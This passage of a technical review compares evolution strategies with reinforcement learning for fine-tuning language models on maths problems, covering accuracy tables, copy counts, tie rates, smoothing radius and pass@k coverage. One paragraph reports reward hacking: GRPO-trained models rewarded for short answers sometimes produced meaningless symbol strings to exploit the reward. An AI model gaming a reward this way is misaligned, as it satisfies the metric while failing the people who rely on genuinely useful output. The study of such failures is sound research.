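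The experiments used 30 copies, s = 0.001 and η = 0.0005 for every model, but the reinforcement learning was tuned separately for each. The copies produced 3 million answers over 500 steps on 200 training problems, and the competing methods had the same budget. The table gives the accuracy on 2,000 other problems.

| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
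|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The advantage does not carry over to every task. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores over five models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, of 72.07% for the plain evolution strategy and 73.26% for GRPO. The paper's own variant, which weights problems by difficulty, reached 73.53%. Cognizant, whose laboratory developed the method, also describes it as competitive with reinforcement learning on mathematics, rather than better, in its post *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026).

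In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a way of cheating the reward usually works only for a narrow range of weights, so the average score over the surrounding weights stays low. Smoothing has the same effect on a narrow well. However, the experiment was small, with two training prompts, eight test prompts and four runs per setting, and nobody measured how wide a range of weights the cheating solutions covered.

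### How many problems the trained models can solve

A model that gets several tries at a problem needs only one of them to succeed. Suppose that model A always solves the same 70 of 100 problems and never solves the others, while model B has a 60% chance of solving each problem on each try. Model A is better with one try, but with two tries model B solves 84 problems on average and model A still solves 70.

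Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found a similar contrast between the two training methods. They trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics problems and measured the share of problems each model solved at least once in k tries, for k up to 128. On GSM8K, the evolution strategy and reinforcement learning typically solved about the same share with two tries, and the evolution strategy solved more with additional tries. With many tries, the untrained Qwen2.5 models also overtook the versions trained by reinforcement learning, but not those trained by the evolution strategy. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* also reports that evolution strategies give broader coverage than GRPO.

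Hayes and colleagues explain this by noting that reinforcement learning directly raises the probability of answers that succeeded, which can crowd out rarer correct ones. The evolution strategy scores whole sets of weights and never acts on individual answers. For the largest models, however, they compared their runs with reinforcement learning models that other groups had trained, so the runs differ in more than the training method.

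### How many copies a step needs

Earlier work had already trained language models with a single pair of copies, displaced in opposite directions. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute much of the difference between one pair and the 30 copies used by Qiu and colleagues to how the copies were scored. A single pair was enough when the score was continuous, in this case the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Qiu and colleagues scored final answers as right or wrong.

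With a continuous score, averaging more pairs per step and taking more steps are interchangeable. Let gᵢ be the gradient estimate from pair i. One step that averages K estimates with step size Kη₀ moves the weights by

Kη₀·(g₁ + … + g_K)/K = η₀·(g₁ + … + g_K)

Taking K steps of size η₀ with one pair each moves the weights by the same sum, as long as the slope hardly changes along the way. So 300 pairs can be used in 10 steps of 30 pairs or 300 steps of one pair, and the total movement has the same mean and variance. This does not hold over a whole training run, because the slope changes.

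Right-or-wrong scores break this rule because they produce ties. If the two copies in a pair solve the same number of problems, their difference is zero and the pair contributes nothing. Let p be the model's accuracy and ρ the correlation between the two copies' results on the same problem. The difference on one problem is 1, 0 or −1 and has variance 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Over B problems the variances add, and a bell curve with the total variance gives the probability of a difference of exactly zero:

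q ≈ 1/√(4πB·p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

Cho and Han tested this formula on three Qwen2.5 models with batches of 4 to 32 GSM8K problems. The measured tie rates ranged from 12.5% to 49.5%, and the formula was off by 2 percentage points on average. For the model with 1.5 billion weights and batches of 16 problems, 19% of pairs tied, so two pairs both tie in only 3.6% of steps. In all 12 combinations of model and batch size, five pairs or fewer were enough for at least a 95% chance that one or more would not tie.

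Ties are thus too rare to explain why training with two pairs failed. Cho and Han attribute the failure to the z-scores, which with two pairs are always +1 and −1 (or ±0.71 under another convention), whether the pairs differ by one problem or by ten. The z-scores can also have the wrong sign. If the displaced copy beats its opposite by three problems in one pair and by one in the other, both displacements seem to help, but the update moves against the second. With 30 copies, the average and standard deviation are much more reliable.

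In their experiments, runs with two pairs and z-scores collapsed towards zero accuracy for all three models, on both GSM8K and TREC, a question-classification task. With the raw score differences, no runs collapsed, and all the models improved on both tasks, except that the smallest did not improve on GSM8K. The model with 1.5 billion weights reached about 55% accuracy on GSM8K.

The collapse could come partly from steps that were too long. From the variance above, a typical raw difference for that model on 16 problems is about 0.13. Cho and Han replaced it with ±1 or ±0.71 without changing the step size η, which made the steps five to seven times as long. Runs with z-scores and a smaller η would help separate the effect of step length from the other effects of z-scoring.

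### What smoothing contributes

When a model always picks the likeliest token, a small enough change to its weights leaves every answer unchanged. The score therefore changes only in jumps, and gradient ascent on it would never change the weights. The smoothed score has a useful gradient because displaced copies of the model get different answers right. Cho and Han cite a bound by Nesterov and Spokoiny under which the gradient of the smoothed score changes by at most 2/s² per unit of distance.

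This benefit is real, but it differs from removing a basin. Reinforcement learning provides it too, without displacing the weights, because it averages over randomly sampled answers and the expected score of a random answer also changes smoothly with the weights. Qiu and colleagues suspect that averaging over weights works better when the score is jagged, but they say direct evidence is still missing.

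Whether the smoothing could remove basins depends on how far it reaches. For a model with 7 billion weights, a displacement of s = 0.001 per weight has a length of 0.001·√(7 × 10⁹), or about 84. The weight vector itself has a length of about 1,700 if the typical weight size is 0.02, a common scale for the random numbers from which language models start. Each copy is therefore about 5% of that length away from the original. This percentage is the ratio of s to the typical weight size, so it doesn't depend on the number of weights.

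*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the length of an update when the score is locally linear. The table shows the lengths these formulas give for the settings used by Qiu and colleagues.

| Quantity | Formula | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement of one copy | s√d | 84 |
| One update | η√(d/K) | 7.6 |
| The part of one update that points up the slope | η | 0.0005 |
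| 500 updates in unrelated directions | η√(500d/K) | 171 |

Almost all of the movement is random. Even if the slope never changed direction, 500 updates would add up to only 0.25 along it. Qiu and colleagues also found that the weights of most of their trained models had changed almost exactly as they would in a random walk.

Dailey and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, using 800 problems for each. Partway through training, the share of copies that beat the original fell to about zero, but the original's score kept rising.

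Because all the copies lie at nearly the same distance from the original, curvature worsens their performance by about the same amount, and the differences between them still reflect the slope. The update is about 11 times shorter than a copy's displacement, so curvature worsens its performance only about 1/120 as much.

Copies made with a smaller radius perform better, and some beat the original at s = 0.0001 or 0.00025, but training at these radii improved the model much less than at s = 0.001. Dailey and colleagues also scored the same 300 directions at radii from 0.0001 to 0.002. In most cases, scores at small and large radii were positively correlated, so directions that looked good nearby also tended to look good farther away. This suggests that the larger radius mainly makes an existing slope easier to measure. If it worked by erasing basins, we would expect the best directions nearby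 to be poor guides farther out.

### Why 30 copies are enough

With 30 copies and 7 billion weights, the error of the gradient estimate is about 15,000 times as long as the gradient. An error of this size is harmless only if most of it points in directions that barely affect the score.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that the score curves strongly along only a few directions, and that the number of these directions does not grow in proportion to model size. In their account, a random displacement moves the model along all of these directions at once, and the rest of the displacement does not help but does little damage.

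The guarantee for random-direction search shows how much this matters. The factor d in it comes from assuming that the loss curves with strength L in every direction. If the actual curvatures add up to tr H, random-direction search needs more steps than gradient descent by a factor of about

1 + (tr H/L + 1)/K

Suppose 100 directions have curvature L and the rest are flat. With K = 30, the factor is about 4.4, whatever the total number of weights. If all 7 billion directions had curvature L, it would be more than 200 million. This calculation ignores measurement error in the scores.

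Liang and colleagues tested their idea on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, using GSM8K, ARC science questions and WinoGrande sentence puzzles. They drew 240 random displacements for each model and measured how much the best of N copies improved on the original. With s = 0.0003, the gain levelled off at about 30 to 40 copies, and larger models did not need more.

This result is weaker evidence than it may seem that only a few directions matter. As Liang and colleagues acknowledge, the best of N random draws levels off as N grows for almost any distribution. For a normal distribution, the best of 30 draws is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is only 2.2. Where the score changes linearly, half of all random displacements improve it, whatever the number of dimensions. The experiment shows that good copies do not become rare as models grow, but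 it does not measure how quickly curvature becomes important with distance. A separate estimate on GSM8K gives more direct support, since it found that the curvature of the smoothed score was concentrated in fewer directions in larger models.

The flat directions can still do some harm. Liang and colleagues found that if the settings stay fixed, the training score often rises and then falls, both with populations of 10, 20 and 30 copies and with GRPO. They reproduced the pattern with a quadratic function of 128 parameters, 16 with curvature 1 and the rest with 0.05. The optimizer climbs quickly along the 16 steep directions, while random displacements build up slowly along the others and eventually lower the score by more than the climb raises it. In this model, the final shortfall is proportional to s²/K, so more copies or a smaller radius reduce it. The accumulated displacements therefore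 limit the evolution strategy much as they limit SGD.

### Whether the optimizer leaves a basin

None of these studies shows a language model leaving a basin. Liang and colleagues come closest by simulating a function with two equal basins separated by a barrier. When the barrier was 1,778 times the noise level, no run crossed it in 5,000 steps. At a ratio of 5.9, 15% of runs crossed, and at 0.6 all did. The simulation confirms the usual escape-time law, but they did not measure a barrier in a language model, and they mention crossings only as a possible additional reason for the late fall in the score.

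None of the 30 copies, all at a distance of 84 from the original, beat it, but this doesn't prove that the original is at a local minimum whose basin the method then escapes. On a steady slope with enough curvature, every copy would also be worse than the original, even though a shorter step in the right direction would improve it.

Other evidence suggests that good solutions lie close to large pretrained models. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, drew random displacements around pretrained models, mostly with s = 0.001, and measured what share improved accuracy on a task. This share grew with model size. They then replaced the sequence of training steps with a single round of sampling, in which they drew up to 5,000 randomly displaced copies, kept the 50 with the best scores, and had these vote on each answer. For models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat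 PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy with the same amount of training compute, although the method must generate 50 answers to every question.

Some of the gain was superficial. For a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K to 86.7%. Of that increase, 19.0 percentage points came from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving more problems.

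A single random displacement cannot climb gradually over a barrier, but it could land on the far side of one. Checking this would require measuring a continuous loss along the line from the original weights to the improved copy, and Gan and Isola report no such measurement. They describe the pretrained weights as lying in a basin already full of good solutions. They also found that the gains level off as models get larger and the number of guesses grows, and suggest that further progress may require searching beyond this neighbourhood, where good solutions could be rare again.
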